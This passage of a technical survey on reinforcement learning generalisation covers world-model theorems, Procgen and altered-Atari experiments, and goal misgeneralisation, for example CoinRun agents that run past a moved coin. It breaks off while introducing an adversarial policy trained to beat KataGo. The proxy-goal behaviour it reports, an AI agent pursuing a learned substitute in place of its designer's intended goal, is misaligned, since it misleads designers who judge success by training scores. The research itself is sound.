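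Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. But observing how often ice and grit occur together does not, in general, reveal which causes which. Together, the two results imply that if the training data are not enough to answer such causal questions, no algorithm can guarantee low regret across all these shifts, whether it learns a policy or an explicit model.

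The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the conditions, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. It holds for "almost all" environments, excluding a few in which effects cancel out exactly. The most serious restriction for reinforcement learning is that the agent's decision must not alter the variables that determine its reward. Choosing a route does not change the weather, but driving a robot changes its position, so the theorem does not cover ordinary MDPs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and shows how to apply the result to POMDPs. Their earlier paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car, which alters the traffic around it.

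The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, objects that real agents have to discover this through sensors that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt had already argued that coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one, so whatever the known case requires is also required in the unknown case. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it does not explain how an agent could identify the shift.

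### Reaching many goals requires a model of what actions do

A second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a deterministic, goal-conditioned policy in an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can reach every state from every other.

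Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the locker and then the charging point, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

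√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses choices to reveal probabilities. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the robot is to slip on a wet patch. The observer gives it the goal of driving over the patch 20 times and either slipping at most r times or slipping more than r times, and its first action must show which of the two it is aiming for. If the true probability of slipping is 0.3, the robot has a 0.42 chance of slipping at most 5 times and a 0.61 chance of slipping at most 6 times. An optimal robot therefore aims for "more than r" when r is 5 and for "at most r" when r is 6. From the switch at r = 6, the observer estimates the probability of slipping as 6/20 = 0.3.

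The estimate improves as n grows, even for an agent that often fails, but the probabilities of rare events remain hard to estimate. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5 and at most 0.0047 for an event with probability 0.001. The second bound is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard without encoding whether a one-in-a-thousand hazard exists. In the previous section's crash example, a hazard that rare reduced a policy's return by 9%, although this theorem does not cover permanent crashes because no other state is reachable after one.

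Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the recovered transition probabilities still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, and Richens and colleagues prove that no similar result could. If every goal has to be met by the next state, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. It behaves identically whether its two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal.

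*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to stochastic policies, provided that δ is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two halves of an either-or goal achieves at least half the best success rate, yet its choice reveals nothing. The paper also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough for deterministic policies.

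The extension to partial observability has limited use. It covers even an agent that cannot see anything, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first choice, such an agent can wander at random and achieve a goal without detecting that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals referred to observations instead, and that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. Real robots usually have limited time, so we can conclude little about them from the extension.

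The two Richens theorems also differ in how much an agent must know. Suppose the robot's town is often rainy and slippery at the same time. To reach new goals there, the robot only needs to predict how often the two occur together. To cope with someone hosing down the pavement on a dry day, it must know that rain makes pavements slippery and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Success on many tasks in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a policy will cope when that environment changes.

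### Remembering which environment it is

In practice, a policy usually has to infer what has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that knows its goal but is not told which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a policy that is nearly optimal in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that state. Such states are similar to the conflict states that Benjamins and colleagues described, but good policies must also be likely to pass through them.

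The theorem also gives a lower bound on the difference. Suppose good policies always reach the state at step 10, a wrong action there lowers the return from that step by at least 10, and the policy's return is within 1 of the best in each environment. With γ = 0.99, the probability of a wrong action is at most 1/(0.99¹⁰ × 10) ≈ 0.11. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memories must then be at least 1 − 0.11 − 0.11 = 0.78, so the memories can rarely be the same.

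No such requirement applies to environments that differ physically but call for the same actions, which Yamin and colleagues call control-equivalent.

The researchers tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a junction with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and knows which arm's end it should reach. In one version of the environment, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. They trained each type of agent eight times and averaged the results.

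| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Window of three recent steps, with actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 75% |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, also told | 78% |

A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier observations forward from step to step. The agent without memory scored well below the 50% it could have reached by always pressing the same button at the junction. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, since the correct response to the same observation was "up" in some episodes and "down" in others, so the network never settled on either and often stayed at the junction until time ran out. The recurrent network scored only 78% even when given information about the controls, which suggests that the recurrent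 agents were limited by difficulty in training as well as by missing information.

The researchers also tried to predict from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the junction, this was impossible, because nothing in the corridor depends on the controls. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the prediction was right at least 97% of the time for the three agents with memory that they examined, and 50% of the time for the one without. The first visit also shows a limit of the theorem, which assumes a policy nearly as good as the best one for each environment. No policy can choose correctly before it has any evidence, so an agent that has to experiment will always do somewhat worse than one that already knows its environment.

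An agent can remember which environment it is in without having a model of that environment. In ForkWorld, a single bit, swapped or not, is enough to identify the environment. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if the memory also contains enough information to predict the value of each action for a range of extra goals that test what happens next. In ForkWorld, they trained a decoder to predict the next position at the junction. Using the memory of the recurrent network that saw only positions, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a predictor that ignored the memory. With the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than such a predictor.

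### What follows for model-free training

Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem leaves no model-free path to general agents. Since an agent must learn a world model anyway, they say, the difficulty of learning one is no longer a reason to avoid designs that use an explicit model. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes a policy might master many long tasks without learning how its environment works. But the theorems concern the information in the finished policy, regardless of how it was trained, so they don't show that model-free training must fail. A policy trained only on rewards would also contain a model if it met their conditions. Experiments are needed to determine whether rewards are an efficient way to acquire that information, including experiments with agents built around an explicit world model.

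The theorems also use "contain" in a weak sense, meaning that a model can be reconstructed from the agent's choices. The Alignment Forum post objects to the term "world model" because this does not show that the agent consults a model internally. Richens and colleagues likewise say their proof establishes that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The difference matters to an engineer, who can correct the parcel's mass directly in an MPC model. With a neural network, the engineer may be able to recover the same information only by posing a long series of artificial goals, and recovering it would not by itself provide a way to change it.

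Most policies in use face a narrower range of changes than the theorems assume, and they can often do well while remembering or representing far less. The steering rule u = −(2/3)x from the previous section has no memory, yet its return, out of 100, is within about 0.2 of the best possible for any wheel response b between 0.5 and 2.5. b cannot be recovered from the rule's behaviour, because the rule gives the same u for a given x whatever b is. This is consistent with the theorems, because the range of b is narrow enough for one rule to work well throughout.

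Extra information can therefore be worth very little. Benjamins and colleagues found this when they gave agents the length of a pendulum, and memory brought no benefit in a racing experiment on transfer to real machines. Extra information becomes essential if a faulty repair might reverse the robot's steering, making b negative, because no fixed gain works for both signs of b, as with the mirrored camera. Even then, the robot has to remember only whether its last correction moved it towards the centre or away from it, and doesn't need a full model of its motion.

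## Experiments on unseen levels of the same game

Some of the cleanest experiments on how learned policies cope with new environments use video games with computer-generated levels. A level generator is a program that turns a number, the seed, into a level with its own layout and obstacles. Researchers train an agent repeatedly on levels from a fixed set of seeds, then freeze the network and test it on levels from other seeds. Each level is a context, and the training and test levels come from the same distribution, so the generalisation gap measures how much the policy depends on the particular levels it practised.

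### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test agents on unseen levels. A character starts at the left end of each level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. Only the coin earns a reward. The researchers used PPO to train agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. They trained every agent for 256 million steps and repeated each experiment five times.

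| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. Its training score did not predict this, because it was slightly higher than the training score of the agent that generalised best.

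The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a second game, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only nearby cells. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the design to 16 games, known together as Procgen. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in performance between training levels and unseen ones. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many older game benchmarks. Those agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried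 over when the order was random.

Training on every size of level set takes a lot of computation, so the researchers recommended a standard test with 500 training levels and 200 million steps. An easier version uses 200 levels and 25 million steps.

### Where Procgen results stand

The 200-level version is still in use, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that standard PPO has a significant gap in all 16 games. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing an untrained agent's score.

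Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random button presses on the same levels. The most striking result came from Heist, a maze game that pays 10 for each completed level. After 8 million steps of PPO on 200 levels, the agents completed about 29% of new levels, compared with about 32% for random play.

Keshari then trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. The average score on training levels rose from 4.4 to 6.9, while the score on new levels rose only from 2.9 to 3.0. The gap between the two grew from 1.5 to 3.9, so in this game it mostly measures how well the agent has learned its training levels.

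The result also depends on how the agent uses its network's action probabilities. It can sample an action from them or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.9 on new levels with sampling and 0.6 when the agent always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. Without sampling, the agent may get stuck, as in the previous section's guessing game, where a policy with neither memory nor randomness repeats a wrong answer forever. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the cause. In another game, FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better.

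Keshari also checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven test on new levels, and all eleven sample actions from their PPO-style policies. This consistency makes comparisons between them fairer, although nine sample by default, without an explicit choice in the evaluation code.

Keshari's agents had small training budgets and don't represent the best available methods, but Heist is hard for better agents too. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Heist and Maze as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and notes that most earlier methods had barely improved on random movement in them.

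### Why more levels narrow the gap

When the supply of levels was unlimited, the CoinRun agent played about 2 million of them during training. Over the same number of plays, an agent limited to 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and an agent limited to 16,000 would play each one about 125 times. A network can learn 100 levels as 100 separate sequences of jumps, each triggered by details of the scenery. Learning 16,000 sequences takes far more capacity, and the agent gets much less practice at each. A general rule, such as jumping when an obstacle is close, takes no more capacity for 16,000 levels than for 100, and the agent can practise it on all of them.

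Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea by adding rewards that an agent could learn only by memorising them. In one experiment, they divided the states of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, into three regions and multiplied the reward in some regions by a random number between −1 and 1. Each starting state had its own fixed multipliers, unrelated to those of other starting states. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, but agents trained on 100 seeds could not and learned the true reward instead, until the researchers randomised all three regions.

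More complicated tasks needed more seeds. For a simulated arm throwing a ball into a box, five seeds were enough for the policy to cope with new box positions. When the arm had to hit the right one of five boxes, a gap remained even with 100 seeds.

Training on more levels can also improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited number. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a natural curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on some levels that help it with others.

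Training on more levels favours any rule that works on all of them, which may not be the rule the designer intended. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent can succeed by running right without learning to seek the coin, and only a test with the coin elsewhere would reveal this. An agent may also rely on anything else the levels share, such as the rules, the physics and the image format, so one that solves 98% of new CoinRun levels may still fail if gravity is weaker or the picture is blurred. Success may also not carry over to levels from a different source. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator produced the training levels.

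### Regularisation and added randomness

When training levels are limited, regularisation can make it harder for a network to memorise their details. Cobbe and colleagues tried several regularisation techniques on 500 CoinRun levels. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation rescales the signals inside it. All three improved results on new levels, as did image augmentation, which alters the picture during training. Dropout helped less than L2. Combining L2, batch normalisation and augmentation was only slightly better than using one of them, so they may address similar problems.

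Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased the bonus that PPO gives for unpredictable behaviour. This fits the explanation above, since a random action takes the agent off a memorised path, so it has to react to what it sees. The comparison is not quite even, because these agents trained for twice as long as the ones with L2.

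The choice of network also matters. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, a small network solved 71% of new levels, compared with 80% for the larger one in the table. On Procgen, larger networks learned faster and generalised better.

Some newer work regularises the network's internal features. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that represent game states in a curved space, which suits the way possible futures branch. Training such agents tends to be unstable, but limiting the size of the features, along with two other changes, raised test return on Procgen by 52% over earlier agents of this kind. Much of this gain may come from better learning in general, so it does not imply a smaller gap between training and test performance.

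### Wider exploration

An agent can also fail on a new level because it ends up in situations it never explored in training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) show this in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in an adjacent corner, four moves away. It gets a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other move, so the best return is 1.88. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The best return from there is 1.72, but an agent that doesn't reach the goal within the 250-step limit gets −10.

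Both of the learning methods they compared keep a separate score for every square and action, so the results have nothing to do with how a neural network sees the grid. One method takes the action with the highest score, except that it sometimes acts at random. The other adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

score + c√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Both methods quickly learned the training task. In the test, the method with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the method without it often did badly, even when it had acted at random 90% of the time in training.

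For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which trains several estimates of each action's value and explores where they disagree, because disagreement indicates that the agent needs more experience. EDE does not seek out uncertainty that remains however much the agent plays, such as when the agent cannot tell which level it is in. In an ablation, a version of EDE that explored using both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse.

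The table compares scores for EDE and PPO after training on 200 levels.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

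EDE scored six times as much as PPO on new BigFish levels, but it also scored much higher on the training levels, so the gap between training and new levels was almost the same for both methods, 5.4 against 5.5. In CoinRun, EDE's gap was about zero only because it scored poorly on both sets of levels. EDE beat PPO on new levels in eight of the 16 games. It scored 0.7 in Miner, where PPO scored 8.4.

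This is good evidence that exploration can help a lot in some games, but not that it helps in general. PPO also differs from EDE in more than exploration, so QR-DQN, which EDE builds on, is a fairer baseline. EDE's median score across the games was almost three times QR-DQN's, but training took about 2.4 times as long.

Exploration can help even when the agent learns by imitation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* compares networks that copy ordinary expert players with networks that copy "blindfolded" experts, who could not see some of the task's information and so had to explore. Both approached the maximum training score on 200 levels of Maze and Heist. With further training, the networks that copied blindfolded experts kept improving on new levels, while the others got slightly worse.

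### Ensembles and distillation

In policy distillation, a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained agent. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) distil the same agent several times and average the outputs of the resulting networks. The networks start from different random weights, so their errors on unfamiliar inputs partly cancel out.

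Under strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, they prove that the average of N networks falls short of the best policy in the test contexts by at most an amount proportional to

κA + B/√N

Here A and B are constants, and κ measures how poorly the training contexts cover the full range. Adding networks shrinks only the second term, so it cannot make up for contexts missing from training.

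Their experiment with a simulated arm shows the same pattern. The arm has to reach a target from a shoulder position that can lie anywhere on a circle. With four training positions, the test return was 0.78 for one distilled network, 0.86 for 10 and 0.98 for 100, compared with 1.17 in training. One network with eight training positions reached 1.11, so doubling the number of positions helped more than using 100 times as many networks.

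More varied data from the same contexts can help too. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, the researchers had a separate agent explore at the start of each episode so that the data covered more situations. The original agent scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in the test. An ensemble of 10 networks distilled from the more varied data did significantly better than the original agent in new layouts. Collecting the data took only about 12% more experience than the original training. The researchers did not test the method on Procgen.

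### Curricula of generated levels

A curriculum changes which levels the agent practises and when. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a method from 2021, scores each level by how wrong the agent's predictions of its return were. A large error suggests the agent still has something to learn there. PLR mostly replays levels with high scores, but also gives some weight to levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

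In the results Jiang and colleagues compiled, PLR beat PPO on new levels in 14 of the 16 Procgen games and tied in one. Some gains were tiny, such as 8.6 to 8.8 in CoinRun, and others were large, such as 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish. In Heist the score rose only from 2.5 to 2.9, still around what random play scored in Keshari's tests. PLR can improve how an agent uses its 200 training levels, but it does not give the agent more levels to train on.

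*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit with a world model that generates the practice material. The model learns from recordings of seven Procgen games, and the agent then trains entirely inside the model's predictions. Half the time, the agent starts from a situation where it previously did better than it expected, which also suggests there is more to learn. Otherwise it starts from a random recorded situation. The agents did significantly better on new levels than the strongest comparison methods. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) applies the idea outside games, training drones on an adaptive curriculum of generated racetracks.

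### Certificates instead of counted successes

All these experiments measure generalisation by running the agent on new levels and adding up its scores. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) argue that this method takes many tests and does not show which decisions caused a failure. They propose checking every step against a certificate, a learned function that measures progress through a family of related tasks.

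Each task is to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, such as a collision. The certificate gives a number to every state in every task. On successful demonstrations, it has to meet four conditions:

- It is never negative in a safe state.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
- It starts each task lower than it ended the one before.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.

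Suppose the value starts at 6 and falls by at least 0.5 per step. The value cannot drop below zero in a safe state, so the agent will reach the goal within 12 steps without passing through an unsafe state.

A neural network learns the certificate from a planner's demonstrations on the first few tasks. To evaluate a policy, the researchers run it on later tasks and count the states that violate a certificate condition. If the certificate's values along a route are 6, 5, 5.5, 4 and 3, the rise from 5 to 5.5 is one violation in five states, or 20%. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation.

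The experiments used a simulated car and two kinds of robot arm. Each new task moved the start, the goal or both by a fixed distance. Policies trained on four or five tasks and were tested on six or 15 new ones. In every experiment, algorithms with fewer violations also solved more of the new tasks. Obstacles made the tasks much harder, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

Certificates can locate a bad step, which is a real advantage over success counts. However, the agreement between the two measures does not establish that certificates need fewer tests. A certificate is also a neural network trained on only a few tasks, so its values on later tasks depend on how well it generalises. The proof covers only demonstrations that meet the conditions, and a policy could score lower for finding a good route that differs from the planner's. For games like those in Procgen, where a computer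 can run thousands of test episodes with little computation, counting successes is still simpler and more direct.

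## Experiments on altered versions of familiar games

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the other misses. Deep reinforcement learning agents can win easily, but many do it without tracking the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so an agent can put its own paddle in roughly the right place by matching the height of the opponent's. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HackAtari* by making the opponent stand still after each return until the agent had hit the ball back. Agents trained with PPO went from winning by 16 points on average to losing by almost 13, even though a motionless opponent should be easier to beat.

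Relying on the opponent's paddle was a shortcut, because the right action depended only on the ball's position. Tests on new levels often can't reveal a shortcut, because the cue still predicts the right action there. Altering one feature of a familiar game can reveal it by breaking the link between the cue and what it stood in for.

Inspecting the network may not reveal the shortcut either. Researchers often do this with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. In Pong, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as an observer would expect from an agent that played properly. A map can indicate that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's choice, but not how the agent uses it.

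### Editing a game while it runs

HackAtari alters Atari games by changing numbers in the console's memory during play, because the games are closed programs whose rules researchers can't easily rewrite. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' movement.

Keeping the opponent in Pong motionless took more work. The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and it overwrites any change to one of them at the next step, so HackAtari changes the other. It compares the ball's last two positions, and if the ball is heading for the agent, it puts the opponent's paddle back where the paddle last touched the ball.

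The 2024 collection had 50 variations of 16 games. The researchers trained PPO agents on the normal games for 10 million frames, then tested them on the altered versions without further training. They also trained new agents on the altered versions to check that a network could learn them. At least three people practised each normal game and then played both versions. The table shows average scores for six of the changes.

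| Game and change | PPO, normal game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, normal game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars move in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
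| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Agents trained on the altered versions of Pong, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man did about as well as agents usually do on the normal games. The network and the algorithm could therefore learn these versions, and the original agents failed because of what they had learned in training.

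In Kangaroo, the player climbs past monkeys and falling coconuts to rescue a young kangaroo. The altered version removes both dangers. People completed the climb easily, but even agents trained on the altered version scored zero. In the normal game, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys without reaching the top. The altered version has no monkeys to punch, and the PPO agents never found the reward at the top by trial and error. The zero scores therefore reflect poor exploration as well as poor generalisation.

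Some agents still played about as well as people, or better, after their scores dropped. In the altered Pong, the PPO agents did about as badly as the people, and in Boxing with one arm disabled, they still beat the people's average by almost 15 points. The people scored low partly because they had far less practice than the agents. A large drop does show that an agent's skill depended on something the change removed.

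### The 2025 comparison with human players

A year later, the same group ran a larger comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025). They trained several kinds of agent for 200 million frames, 20 times as many as before, and tested them alongside human players on altered versions of 15 games. Most of the changes made the games easier.

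People clearly improved on 11 of the 15 games. The best deep agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10. IMPALA is a model-free method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Agents struggled even with tasks that seem trivial, such as crossing the road in Freeway when no cars are moving (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025, study web page).

Not every agent depends heavily on the opponent's paddle in Pong. When the opponent stood still, IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, while the other deep agents' scores collapsed. The study also counts Bowling as a drop for IMPALA, although its raw score rose.

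The researchers recruited 160 people, but they report analysing 128 in one place and 134 in another, and they give the number of variations as both 30 and 32. These discrepancies make the exact counts less reliable, but they are too small to account for the difference between people and agents.

The agents may have failed because they had trouble recognising objects in an altered image. The researchers could check this because some of their agents were object-centred, meaning they received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Colour changes had no effect on these agents, as expected if the list leaves out colour, but they still failed on most changes to how a game played. In Pong, for example, the list still includes the opponent's paddle, so an agent can copy its height as easily as it could from an image.

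Delfosse and colleagues did not test any agent with a world model, though they mention Dreamer, which trains on the predictions of a model it has learned. We therefore can't tell from their study whether such agents would avoid the same shortcuts.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that runs on graphics processors. Rebuilding the games allowed changes that could not be made by editing a game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of these games for 10 million steps and then altered the games. Most changes lowered the agents' scores, including many that made a game simpler. In several games, changing only how objects looked was enough to make the agents fail.

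They also caution that changes that alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy make poor tests of generalisation. Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality addresses the same problem. By this standard, the motionless opponent in Pong is a good test, since a player who follows the ball can win both versions. One-armed Boxing is a weaker test, because a boxer who relied on the missing arm has to fight differently, and human players' scores also fell.

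### Prior knowledge and the limits of a single game

The 2025 study's comparison between humans and agents was uneven because the human players read a description of each game and of how it had changed. They knew in advance, for example, that an opponent would stand still, whereas the agents had to cope with the changes without being told about them.

People also started with knowledge from everyday life, such as that a stationary car is harmless and that a player should watch the ball. An agent that starts from random weights can learn only from the images and rewards of one game. In normal Pong, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle produce nearly the same actions and the same rewards, so the agent cannot tell from its experience which of the two matters. The paddle may be easier to learn from because it is bigger than the ball.

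Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity underspecification. Ghosh and colleagues' zookeeper robot had the same problem with its maps. More training on the same game can't resolve this ambiguity. The learning algorithm's biases determine which rule it learns, and if those biases don't match the designer's intent, failure in new conditions is unavoidable.

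The objection is a good one, and it undermines the claim in the study's title, because the experiment can't separate a difference in intelligence from a difference in what people and agents had been able to learn beforehand. But the agents did much worse when the games became easier, even though their weights hadn't changed, and that result doesn't depend on any comparison with people. A high score in one fixed game, even after 200 million frames of training, is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned the cues that matter.

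PPO beat the motionless opponent when trained against one, so the study does not show that deep reinforcement learning cannot learn those cues. A fairer test would train agents on some variations of a game and test them on others. JAXtari makes this more practical, since PPO can train on images for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

### The misplaced coin

The Atari agents mostly lost their skill when the game changed. An agent can also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

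The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Langosco et al., 2022) uses the game CoinRun. The researchers trained PPO agents on levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59% of the misplaced coins. A baseline agent collected 55.5%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at staying alive.

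To find out what the agents were heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. PPO also trains a second network output, called the critic, which estimates the return from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and they were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, each as a substitute for the coin.

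In other experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because the agent couldn't tell from its training whether the colour or the shape mattered.

An agent can also learn a substitute goal that is useful only up to a point. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

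Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary rule with no goal. In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was goal-directed when it went straight to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised a path and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for games like CoinRun they rely on experiments such as the passable wall.

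More varied training can fix the problem, and sometimes a little variety is enough. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' ability to find it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, whose agents learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents still relied on its location until the region was quite large.

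These remedies work only if the designer knows which feature to vary. The designer of CoinRun could easily have overlooked the coin's position, because agents solved almost every level without using it.

### Unfamiliar opponents in Go

In the board game Go, the opponent's style can change while the rules and board stay the same. The opponent is part of the program's environment, so a new style of play changes the dynamics.

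KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human under normal conditions. It learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search that looks ahead using the rules of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

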